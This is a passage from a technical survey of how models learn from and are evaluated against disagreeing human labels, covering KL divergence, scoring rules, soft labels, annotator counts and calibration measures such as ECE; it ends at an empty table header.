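This shorthand has led to a common error. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use the same shares, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and state that reverse KL is lowest when the model answers (1, 0, 0). That answer gives a reverse KL of $\log_2(1/0.6)$, or 0.74 bits. The true shares give zero, the lowest value any KL divergence can take. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) correctly states that if the model can represent the target distribution, minimizing KL in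 either direction gives the target itself.

Forward and reverse KL differ when the model can't represent the target. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, works out the extreme case, where the model must choose a single component of a mixture. Reverse KL is then the negative log of that component's share. For the 6–3–1 question this gives 0.74 bits for A, 1.74 for B and 3.32 for C, so the majority answer scores best. Forward KL is infinite for all three. A model that leaves out only C, and keeps A and B at two to one, has a reverse KL of 0.15 bits, but its forward KL is still infinite.

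A more realistic limitation is that a model can't tell two situations apart and has to give the same probabilities in both, as in the sofa example. Under forward KL, the best single set of probabilities is the average of the shares in the two cases, which is 45% "white", 30% "beige" and 25% "tan". Under reverse KL, it is proportional to the geometric mean of the shares, which gives about 55% "white", 45% "beige" and no "tan". Nobody typed "tan" in the first case, and reverse KL infinitely penalizes any probability on an answer with no votes. The model would therefore never give "tan" as an answer, even though half the people do in the second case.

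Even a model that could represent the human shares may not reach them before training stops. Suppose it currently answers 98/1/1 on the 6–3–1 question. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradients for both directions of KL, which determine how hard each training step pushes the model's probabilities. For forward KL, the push on B is the gap between the model's probability and the human share, 0.29. For reverse KL, the push is weighted by the model's probability for B, which is only 0.01, and comes to about 0.04. An answer with very low probability therefore recovers slowly under reverse KL.

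*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same practical point about distillation, in which a small language model learns to imitate a large one. Forward and reverse KL are equivalent only with enough capacity and exact optimisation, and distillation rarely meets either condition. So Singh and colleagues' preference for forward KL is sensible for contested questions, because it is the safer choice for an imperfect model.

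### Ratings on a scale

When answers are numbers, graders often score them by distance. The average squared error of a rating $a$ is

$$(a - \text{mean})^2 + \text{variance}$$

so the best response is always the mean, as with the joke that half the people rated 1 and half rated 5. A model that reproduced that split, answering 1 half the time and 5 half the time, would have twice the error of one that always answered 3. Squared error therefore penalises a model for matching the spread.

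Absolute error rewards the median instead. When ratings are split evenly between 1 and 5, every answer from 1 to 5 has the same average absolute error of 2, so none scores better than another. If six people say 1 and four say 5, the best answer under squared error is the mean, 2.6, which is a compromise between the two groups. The best answer under absolute error is the median, 1, which matches the majority's rating and doesn't reflect the other four people's ratings.

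*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) sets out this correspondence between error measures and summaries. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either announce the scoring function in advance or say which summary they want. Someone who asks ten people to rate a joke and then tells a model to "predict the rating" has specified neither the scoring function nor the summary.

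An evaluator who wants to know how ratings are spread can ask for probabilities and use the continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend partly because it gives credit for near misses. If the person said 5, the Brier and log scores treat probability placed on 4 as no better than probability placed on 1. Written as an error, the ranked score is the average distance between a rating drawn from the model's forecast and the person's rating, minus half the average distance between two ratings drawn from the forecast. For the evenly split joke, a forecast that is certain of 3 has an error of 2, and equal probability on all five ratings gives 1.2. The true forecast, half on 1 and half on 5, gives 1, so the model does best by reporting that people either loved the joke or hated it.

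### Credit for "I don't know"

So far the model has always had to answer. Tests of factual knowledge usually allow it to decline, but they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" is never the best response under such a rule, since a guess has some chance of being right. They argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

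Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold $t$, subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, and give 0 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $c$, answering has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% means losing one point for an error, 75% means losing three, and 90% means losing nine. Paying $t$ for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

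In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects the choice between a cautious system and a bolder one. They gave four models from 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions. In the cautious version, each model answered twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, caution lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the instructions stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, caution raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. With larger penalties, the ordinary versions of all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

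This works well for facts but not for contested questions. Suppose 60% of people say A and 30% say B, and the grader checks the model's answer against one randomly chosen person, so A has a 60% chance of counting as correct. The highest-scoring response is "A" at a threshold of 50% and "I don't know" at 75%. Neither response shows that 30% of people said B, and "I don't know" is misleading if the model can accurately report how people are divided. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are too few categories, and that there are many other ways to signal uncertainty.

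Using many thresholds recovers more information. Suppose a model with confidence $c$ answers whenever the threshold is below $c$, and otherwise takes the abstention credit. Let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 + y - (c - y)^2\,\right]$$

The part that depends on the model, $y - (c-y)^2$, is a reward some developers already use to train calibrated models. The model states an answer and a confidence, earns a point if the answer is right, and loses the squared error of its confidence (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*).

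On the 6–3–1 question, if the answer is again checked against one random person, an answer with vote share $p_i$ and stated confidence $c$ has an expected reward of $p_i^2 - (c - p_i)^2$. This is highest when $c = p_i$, where it equals 0.36 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for C, so the best response is "A, 60% confident". A reader would learn how many people disagree with A, but not what they think instead.

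### Paying for several answers

In multi-answer reinforcement learning, also from Puri and colleagues, the model lists a fixed number of different answers and earns a point for each one in an accepted set. If the accepted set is one random person's answer to the 6–3–1 question, the best pair is A and B, which together earn 0.9 points on average. The order of the list doesn't affect the reward. In a second version, the model also gives its confidence in each answer, and the average squared error of those confidences is subtracted from the reward. With three answers allowed, the model earns the most by giving the full human distribution: A 60%, B 30%, C 10%.

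The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on several tasks. The one closest to a question with many answers is DDXPlus, a medical dataset of patients' symptoms and histories in which several diagnoses may be plausible for each patient. Coverage measures how many correct diagnoses a set of three contains. For models trained to give one answer, they sampled three separate responses. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy for the top answer.

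| Training | Coverage | Top-answer accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| One answer, then prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | not reported |
| Three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| One answer with confidence | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Three answers with confidences | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Rewarding a model for a set of answers instead of one raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 and lowered top-answer accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. The drop in accuracy may come mostly from having to write a list, rather than from training for breadth. The single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 0.42 when the researchers prompted it for three diagnoses without any new training.

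The trade-off also didn't appear on trivia questions with some of the necessary information removed, or on short programming tasks. Top-answer accuracy on the trivia questions was 0.19 with either kind of training, and on the programming tasks it rose from 0.29 to 0.49. The multi-answer model also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes). On DDXPlus, it produced three diagnoses in 677 tokens, compared with 1,191 for three separate responses.

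The confidence reward had a much larger effect on calibration than on coverage, as expected from the arithmetic. It worked less well on the trivia questions, where the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100% even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward should in principle have corrected this, but the model rarely tried other totals during training, so it had little chance to learn that lower confidences would earn more.

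None of these tasks involves a dispute about values. The diagnoses are uncertain because the patient's description is incomplete, the trivia questions have one right answer that the model can't fully work out, and any program that passes the tests counts as correct in the programming tasks. In each case, the dataset determines which answers count. For a contested question, whoever applies the method has to decide which answers count, and that decision changes what the model learns. If the grader accepts every answer that anyone gave, A, B and C are all correct, and the best response is to list them with 100% confidence in each. For the confidences to match the share of people who gave each answer, the grader has to check the list against one person's answer at a time.

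## What do models learn from the full spread of human labels?

A model gets the best log score when it states the true share of people who chose each label, so training on this score should teach it how people's answers are split. In practice, the result depends on how many votes each item has and on whether the model can recognise disputed items it hasn't seen before.

Many of the experiments use natural language inference, in which people read two sentences and judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs, has 100 people's judgements on each pair. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives 62 "implies", 25 "neutral" and 13 "contradicts" as a typical split.

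### From votes to a loss

To make a soft label, a developer divides each count by the number of voters, which here gives 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. Given the sentences, the model outputs three probabilities. Over many passes through the data, training adjusts the model to lower the soft cross-entropy, the same loss that Ilievski and Feng used for visual questions.

The developer could instead skip the averaging and treat each person's vote as a separate training example with a hard label. Take the comment that six people called toxic and four did not, and a model that currently answers 90/10. Each "toxic" vote produces a loss of 0.15 bits, and each "not toxic" vote produces a loss of 3.32 bits. The average over the ten votes is 1.42 bits, exactly the loss from the 60/40 soft label. In general, if $n_k$ of $n$ people gave answer $k$, and person $j$ gave answer $y_j$, then

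$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log q_{y_j} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

This holds when every vote on an item counts equally. Across a dataset, every item must also count equally. If one comment has twenty votes and another has five, treating each vote as a training example gives the first comment four times the weight, unless the developer divides each vote's loss by the number of votes on that comment.

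*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a model that sees one randomly drawn vote per item on each pass. The expected loss is the same, but the individual training steps differ. In the 90/10 example, the soft label always pushes the model's raw score for "toxic" down by 0.3. A single "toxic" vote pushes it up by 0.1, and a single "not toxic" vote pushes it down by 0.9. Averaged over the votes, these steps also lower the score by 0.3, but they add noise equal to one minus the sum of the squared vote shares. The noise is zero on a unanimous comment and 0.48 on this one, so it is concentrated on the items that divide people.

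### Fifty votes per image

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early test of soft labels. Its dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 human judgements, about 51 for each of 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Each photograph is only 32 pixels wide, so people often disagree about what it shows.

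Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on the original hard labels and on soft labels, which give the share of people who chose each category. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On images chosen to be unlike the training data, such as zebras in the "horse" category, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Confidence changed more than accuracy, with the soft-label models much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

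They also tried training on sampled votes, which gave nearly the same result as soft labels for VGG, one of the eight classifiers. Its cross-entropy against the human labels was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels, 0.34 with soft labels and 0.35 with sampled votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found the two methods equivalent, using a different classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10H. Its KL divergence from the human shares was 0.575 with majority labels, 0.356 with soft labels and 0.352 with votes redrawn on every pass.

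The votes need to keep changing. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn vote for 50 passes before drawing another, the loss against the human shares rose from 0.50 to 0.67. A model can memorise a vote that stays fixed and then learn only one person's answer to each item. Published datasets with a single annotator per item have this problem because each item's vote never changes, although a model can still learn something about disagreement from similar items that other people labelled differently.

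When each image had only 5 to 50 votes, presenting the votes one at a time did slightly better than averaging them into a soft label in all 12 comparisons. Each comparison had only five runs, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence for preferring either method, but it is good evidence that a developer who has the raw votes loses little by using them directly.

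### Three datasets, one change

Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels more strictly. A large pretrained model turned each text or image into an embedding, and they trained only a small classifier on top. They chose the training settings separately for hard and soft labels, then ran each version ten times. Besides ChaosNLI, they used 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, selected to include many disputed ones, and POPQUORN, a set of texts that people rated for politeness.

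| Dataset | Votes per item | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, selected images | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the human shares on all three datasets. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but that is the figure for the image dataset alone. The reductions on ChaosNLI and POPQUORN were 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%. Accuracy, which here means agreement with the majority answer, didn't get worse, but it improved significantly only on ChaosNLI.

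A model can have a low average KL divergence even if it is no more uncertain on the items that divide people. To test for this, Singh and colleagues correlated the entropy of the human answers to each item with the entropy of the model's probabilities. On ChaosNLI, soft labels raised this correlation from 0.130 to 0.284. That is still weak, since the model's uncertainty accounted for about 8% of the variation in human disagreement.

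The small classifier was probably part of the problem. Kohli trained a whole language model on ChaosNLI instead of a classifier on top of fixed embeddings. Training on hard labels gave an uncertainty correlation of 0.487, and training on soft labels gave 0.643. Even the hard-label version tracked disagreement better than Singh and colleagues' soft-label classifier.

### Could plain label smoothing do the same?

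These gains might have a dull explanation. Hard labels make models overconfident, and almost any softer target would reduce that. Label smoothing is the standard way to soften a target without collecting more votes. It takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability away from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all $K$ options:

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k = \text{majority answer}] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

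With three options and $\alpha = 0.3$, label smoothing gives every sentence pair a target of 80/10/10, whether 99 out of 100 annotators chose the top label or only 45 did. If these targets worked as well as real votes, 100 annotators would add nothing that a developer couldn't get from the smoothing formula.

Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing and compared them with soft labels from all 100 votes. The last two columns below show the KL divergence for the third of test items on which people disagreed least and the third on which they disagreed most.

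| Training target | KL, all items | Uncertainty correlation | KL, least disputed third | KL, most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.158 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.460 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 | 0.265 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Smoothing at its best strength, $\alpha = 0.2$, lowered KL divergence from the human distribution to 0.175, closing a little over half the gap between hard and soft labels. But no amount of smoothing improved the uncertainty correlation, because a model can't learn which questions are contested from targets that treat them all as equally contested. The heaviest smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed items, where an almost even target happens to be about right, but it more than doubled the error on the items people agreed about.

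Adjusting the model's confidence after training didn't help much either. Temperature scaling, one such method, sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor. With it, the best smoothed model reached a KL divergence of 0.161 and a correlation of 0.494.

This comparison may be circular, because the soft-label model was trained on votes from the same 100 people whose votes were used to test it. Kohli repeated the experiment with 80 people's votes for training and the other 20 people's votes for testing. The soft-label model still had the higher correlation, 0.577 against 0.417 for the best smoothed model. Soft labels also did better in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image experiment, where they raised the uncertainty correlation from 0.29 to 0.39, while smoothing lowered it to 0.21. So reducing overconfidence explains some of the improvement in KL divergence but none of the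 improvement in ranking.

### How many annotators are enough?

Few projects can afford 100 votes per item. Kohli randomly sampled smaller groups of voters, trained on only their votes, and measured how much of the improvement of full soft labels over hard labels remained. The same experiment showed a similar pattern on DICES-990, a dataset in which people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe.

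| Votes per item | ChaosNLI: KL gain kept | ChaosNLI: correlation gain kept | DICES-990: KL gain kept | DICES-990: correlation gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten votes per item are enough to match the distribution well, but ranking items by how disputed they are takes 20 to 50. KL divergence, which measures the match, depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, and a few votes are enough to estimate that fairly well. Entropy, which measures how disputed an item is, also depends on the smaller shares. On the 62/25/13 item, three random voters would all agree about a quarter of the time, making a contested item look settled. Ten voters would all agree less than 1% of the time.

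When the group labeling an item is small, adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers before calculating the shares stops an answer nobody chose from counting as impossible. With this correction and ten real votes per item, a model kept 99% of the full gain in KL divergence but only 87% of the gain in correlation.

These numbers are probably somewhat optimistic for a real project, because Kohli used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training. The experiment also kept the number of items constant, so it doesn't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on ten votes for each of 2,000 items or one vote for each of 20,000. Most language datasets have three to five votes per item. Based on Kohli's results, a developer who trains on such a dataset can expect most of the available improvement in KL divergence but only half to two thirds of the improvement in telling disputed items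 apart.

### Human votes and model-made soft labels

A classifier can produce soft labels for much less money than people can. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested whether a classifier's labels are a fair substitute for human ones. They used Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of images that a neural network generated by blending two handwritten digits, with labels taken from an existing classifier's probabilities. The researchers showed 480 people some of these images and some ordinary handwritten digits, and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About six people labelled each image.

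People's most common answer differed from the classifier's on about a third of the blended images, compared with 3% of the ordinary ones. Peterson and colleagues' earlier experiments compared human soft labels with the dataset's original labels, so some of their gain in accuracy could also have come from correcting wrong labels.

Pavlovic and colleagues separated these two effects by also training on the new human majority answers. On blended images that people disagreed about, LeNet, a small image-recognition network, agreed with the human majority 56.3% of the time after training on the classifier's labels, 60.7% after training on human majority answers and 65.1% after training on human soft labels. Its KL divergence from the distribution of human labels fell from 1.61 to 0.91 and then to 0.48. On ordinary digits, switching to human majority answers made almost no difference, while soft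 labels added one to five points on the disputed images. Corrected labels therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

Models trained on the classifier's labels were also unsure about different images than people were. For one network, the correlation between its confidence and the share of people who had felt unsure was −0.72 when it was trained on human soft labels, −0.38 when trained on human majority answers and −0.10 when trained on the classifier's labels. The result applies to one method of blending digits and one fairly simple classifier. A current language model might predict people's uncertainty better, and researchers have tested this more directly.

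### Predicting who will disagree

Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi, is a series of public competitions for systems that predict how people's labels will differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which had four datasets covering sarcasm on a six-point scale, irony in nine languages, whether two questions mean the same thing, and natural language inference. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

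One task was to predict the distribution of answers, and the other was to predict each person's answer. For irony and inference, the organisers scored distributions by Manhattan distance, which for a single distribution is twice the total variation distance. For the two rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which treats a prediction of 5 as close if people said 6.

The overall winner, a system by Sorensen and Choi, scored a distance of 0.75 on sarcasm, compared with 1.17 for a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. On irony, the reduction was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.42. The biggest improvements came on the other two datasets, but the leading systems there also had access to the annotators' written explanations of their answers, so those results are weaker evidence of how well systems predict disagreement from the text alone.

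Predicting individuals was harder. On irony, the winner was wrong about a person's answer 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. The three best systems still produced their distributions by predicting each person's answer and adding up the results. Errors about individuals can partly cancel when added up, so a system can predict a group's distribution more accurately than its members' individual answers.

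*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the individual task as taking on one annotator's perspective, given that person's earlier answers and, optionally, demographic information. Sorensen and Choi trained their language model further on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, and they included as many of the person's past answers in its prompt as would fit. Those answers produced large gains, while age, gender and similar details added almost nothing. The runner-up system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also relied on examples in the prompt, ten for each annotator. But every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether any of these systems could predict the answers of new annotators.

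Under Manhattan distance, a system that can't tell similar items apart could score better by leaving out a minority answer. Suppose it can't distinguish three posts, and the shares of people who find them ironic are 0%, 0% and 60%. The average share is 20%, but predicting 0% for all three gives the smallest average distance, because the median minimizes absolute error. One team trained its system directly on this distance and tied for first place on irony.

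Examples in the prompt are less reliable without a record of each person's past answers. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open language models on hate speech, offensive language and abuse. Asking the models to consider several perspectives worked reasonably well with no examples, but adding examples often failed to produce the full range of human judgements. The order of the examples hardly mattered.

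### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them largely on mathematics and programming problems, which usually have one right answer that a program can check. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes models worse at predicting disagreement among human annotators, in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The chat models answered either immediately or after a short chain of thought.

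The researchers asked each model to predict what share of people would answer yes to a question, such as whether a post is hate speech. On items that divided people strongly, the reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. A short chain of thought improved the chat models in 70% of comparisons. With no examples in the prompt, the gap between the predicted and actual share averaged 0.21 for chat models that reasoned first, 0.25 for reasoning models and 0.26 for chat models that answered immediately, across the five datasets and all model sizes. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer rarely helped.

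Reading 40 of the responses suggested a cause. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models considered readers from different backgrounds.

The disputed items are an odd test, though, because Ni and colleagues selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. A program that answered "50%" every time would never miss by more than 0.17, which is less than the average error for each of the three kinds of model. A model could therefore score well by predicting a near-even split on every question. On randomly chosen items, where that strategy would fail, the results were mixed and the reasoning models sometimes did best. The best-supported conclusion is that these reasoning models underestimated strong disagreement, but it is less clear that they were worse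 at recognising it.

How researchers asked the question mattered more than reasoning did. In over 90% of comparisons, asking a model to state a percentage matched the human shares more closely than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Counting worked better for predicting the majority label. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of the shares.

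In Ni and colleagues' tests, small models trained on thousands of human votes often predicted disagreement better than the best language models did. On hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for one such model and 0.46 for the best language model. The exception was a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot responses, where the small models' correlations were almost zero and the best language model's was only 0.23. Neither kind of model could reliably identify which of these responses people would disagree about.

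In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of seven open reasoning models with the human shares on ChaosNLI, before and after each model had reasoned. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that is always finite. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human shares in 19 of 21 tests, even though it made five of the seven models less accurate at predicting the majority label on one of the three sets of questions.

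This doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues, who compared models with different training, whereas Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself. A reasoning model that has to answer before reasoning may be a poor baseline.

Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the same set of questions, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, so models that read the same reasoning nearly always picked the same top answer. But the text explained only 9% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched the human shares, while the choice of model explained 83%. Chains of thought usually end with a conclusion, so a model that reads one can see which answer to rank first but gets little guidance on how many people would choose something else.

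## What does calibration mean when people disagree?

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each, about 90 should be correct. On a contested question, an evaluator first has to decide what "correct" means, and most evaluators count an answer as correct if it matches the majority answer.

The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, such as all those between 80% and 90%. For each bin $B_m$, the evaluator takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

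$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

### A 40-point error for matching people exactly

Suppose a test contains 100 comments, and 60% of people call each one toxic. A model that answers "toxic" with 60% confidence matches the human shares exactly. Its answers always agree with the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, and the gap between its accuracy and its confidence gives it an ECE of 0.40. A model that answers "toxic" with 100% confidence has an ECE of zero, although its total variation distance from the human shares is 0.4. A developer who tuned the first model to reduce its ECE to zero would turn it into the second.

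In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) hold that a model that predicts the human distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. They tested whether expected calibration error (ECE) meets this requirement on part of ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each. An "oracle" that copied the human shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task. The oracle always agrees with the majority, so its ECE is one minus the average share of the majority answer, which must have been about 75%. The oracle's ECE would be lower on most datasets, because ChaosNLI contains only pairs that had divided an earlier group of annotators.

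The choice of reference can also reverse a comparison between two models. In Kohli's experiments, the model trained on hard labels had an ECE of 0.036 and the one trained on soft labels had 0.098, so the hard-label model did better on the standard measure. When Kohli measured calibration against the shares of 100 people instead, the errors were 0.090 for hard labels and 0.031 for soft labels.

### Comparing the model with people on each item

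Baan and colleagues propose dropping the bins and comparing the model with people one item at a time. Their strictest measure, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares. EntCE is the model's entropy minus the human entropy, so a positive value means the model's probabilities are more spread out than the human shares. RankCS is the fraction of items on which the model ranks all the answers in the same order as people.

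EntCE gives zero error to a model that answers 40/60 when people split 60/40, and RankCS accepts a 99/1 answer to the same question because the ranking is right. DistCE detects both mistakes, but it needs many votes per item. Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, but it isn't one when each item has a single vote. In that case it is the linear score in another form, and it rewards full confidence in the most popular answer.

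They used these measures to examine temperature scaling, the most common way to correct a model's confidence after training. It divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$q_i(T) = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. With $T = 0.5$, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. The order of the answers never changes, so temperature scaling can't affect accuracy or RankCS.

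Temperature scaling, tuned to minimise ECE, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling left fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones, because it flattened the model's answers to clear items along with the rest. On average, the model went from more decided than people to less decided.

Baan and colleagues estimated a realistic best case by drawing two samples of 20 votes per item and treating each as a model's prediction. The two samples had almost identical patterns of error, with a KL divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's pattern was far from theirs, with a divergence of 0.69 before scaling and 0.61 after.

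Any measure based on human vote shares has the same faults as the votes. Careless answers count as disagreement, and a 60/40 split may come from two communities, each of which agrees internally.

### Three meanings of "60% toxic"

The 40-point error in the example above arose because the model reported one quantity and the evaluator checked another. "60% toxic" could mean at least three things.

It could be the chance of being right, which makes sense if the comment either breaks a written rule or doesn't. In the earlier example of readers who are right 80% of the time, the majority in a 6–4 vote had about a 94% chance of being right.

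It could be the share of people who agree. This is also the chance that one randomly chosen person would call the comment toxic.

Or it could be the chance that the majority agrees, which depends on the size of the group. If 60% of the public would call a comment toxic, there is a 63% chance that most of a random group of ten will do so, and a 20% chance of a tie. The chance of a "toxic" majority rises to 97% for a group of 100 and almost 100% for a group of 1,000.

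Standard ECE, scored on majority labels, measures how closely a model's confidence matches the rate at which its answers agree with the majority. By this measure, a model with reliable evidence that 60% of people find a comment toxic should give "toxic" a confidence near 100%. This is reasonable for a tool that has to predict a panel's ruling, but the confidence score misleads anyone who reads it as the share of people who agree, or as the chance that the comment really breaks a rule.

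In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) find this ambiguity in the field's explanations of calibration. One widely cited explanation is that events to which a model assigns 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. The "event" could be a person choosing a particular answer or the model's answer being correct.

They argue that a single set of probabilities can't represent both disagreement among people and a model's uncertainty about their views. An even split might mean that people are evenly divided, or that the model can't predict what they think. Likewise, a model might output 60/40 because it predicts with certainty that 60% of people would call a comment toxic, or because it gives a 60% chance that everyone would and a 40% chance that nobody would. Under the first prediction, most of a large group would almost certainly call the comment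 toxic. Under the second, there is only a 60% chance of that.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues propose using a model's probabilities to describe how people's answers are split, and estimating the model's own errors separately. Options for estimating those errors include training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, or training several models and comparing them. If they all give 60/40, the split among people is probably real, but if some give 95/5 and others 5/95, their predictions are unreliable. When a dataset's designers have imposed one standard on everybody, there is no legitimate disagreement to represent, so it is safe to train the probabilities to reflect the chance of being right.

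### Would one randomly chosen person agree?

Evaluators can still use ECE if they change what counts as correct. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw one person's answer at random for each item and check whether the model's top answer matches it. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. They call this measure true-label ECE, although each "true label" is one person's opinion. On the 60/40 comments, "toxic" is correct 60% of the time, so 60% confidence has no error and 100% confidence has an error of 40 points.

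Tao and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show how ordinary calibration can fail. Two of its three clusters of points are clear, and in the third, 70% of labels are one class and 30% another. They trained a model and then fitted a temperature, both using majority labels. The standard ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, while the true-label ECE rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

Using majority labels as the training target makes the fitted temperature too low, because log loss in the disputed cluster is then lowest at 100% confidence, instead of at 70% as with the human shares. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10H, the set of photographs with about 51 votes each, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with human shares.

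The proposed methods mostly keep existing calibration tools and change the target they are fitted to. The simplest fits the temperature to the share of people who chose each answer. Another fits it to one randomly drawn vote per item, which has the same expected loss. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It recalculates each answer's score from a weighted combination of all the scores, so it can correct a model that systematically confuses two answers.

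There is also a method for developers who have only majority labels. It measures how far the model's confidence in the majority answer falls short of 100% on average, and uses that as the strength of label smoothing. If average confidence is 80%, it spreads 20% of the target evenly over all the answers and then fits the temperature. This table gives the true-label ECE, in percent, for five of the eight models that Tao and colleagues tested:

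| Data and model | No calibration | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, smoothed majority labels | Temperature, one vote per item | Temperature, human shares | Dirichlet, human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
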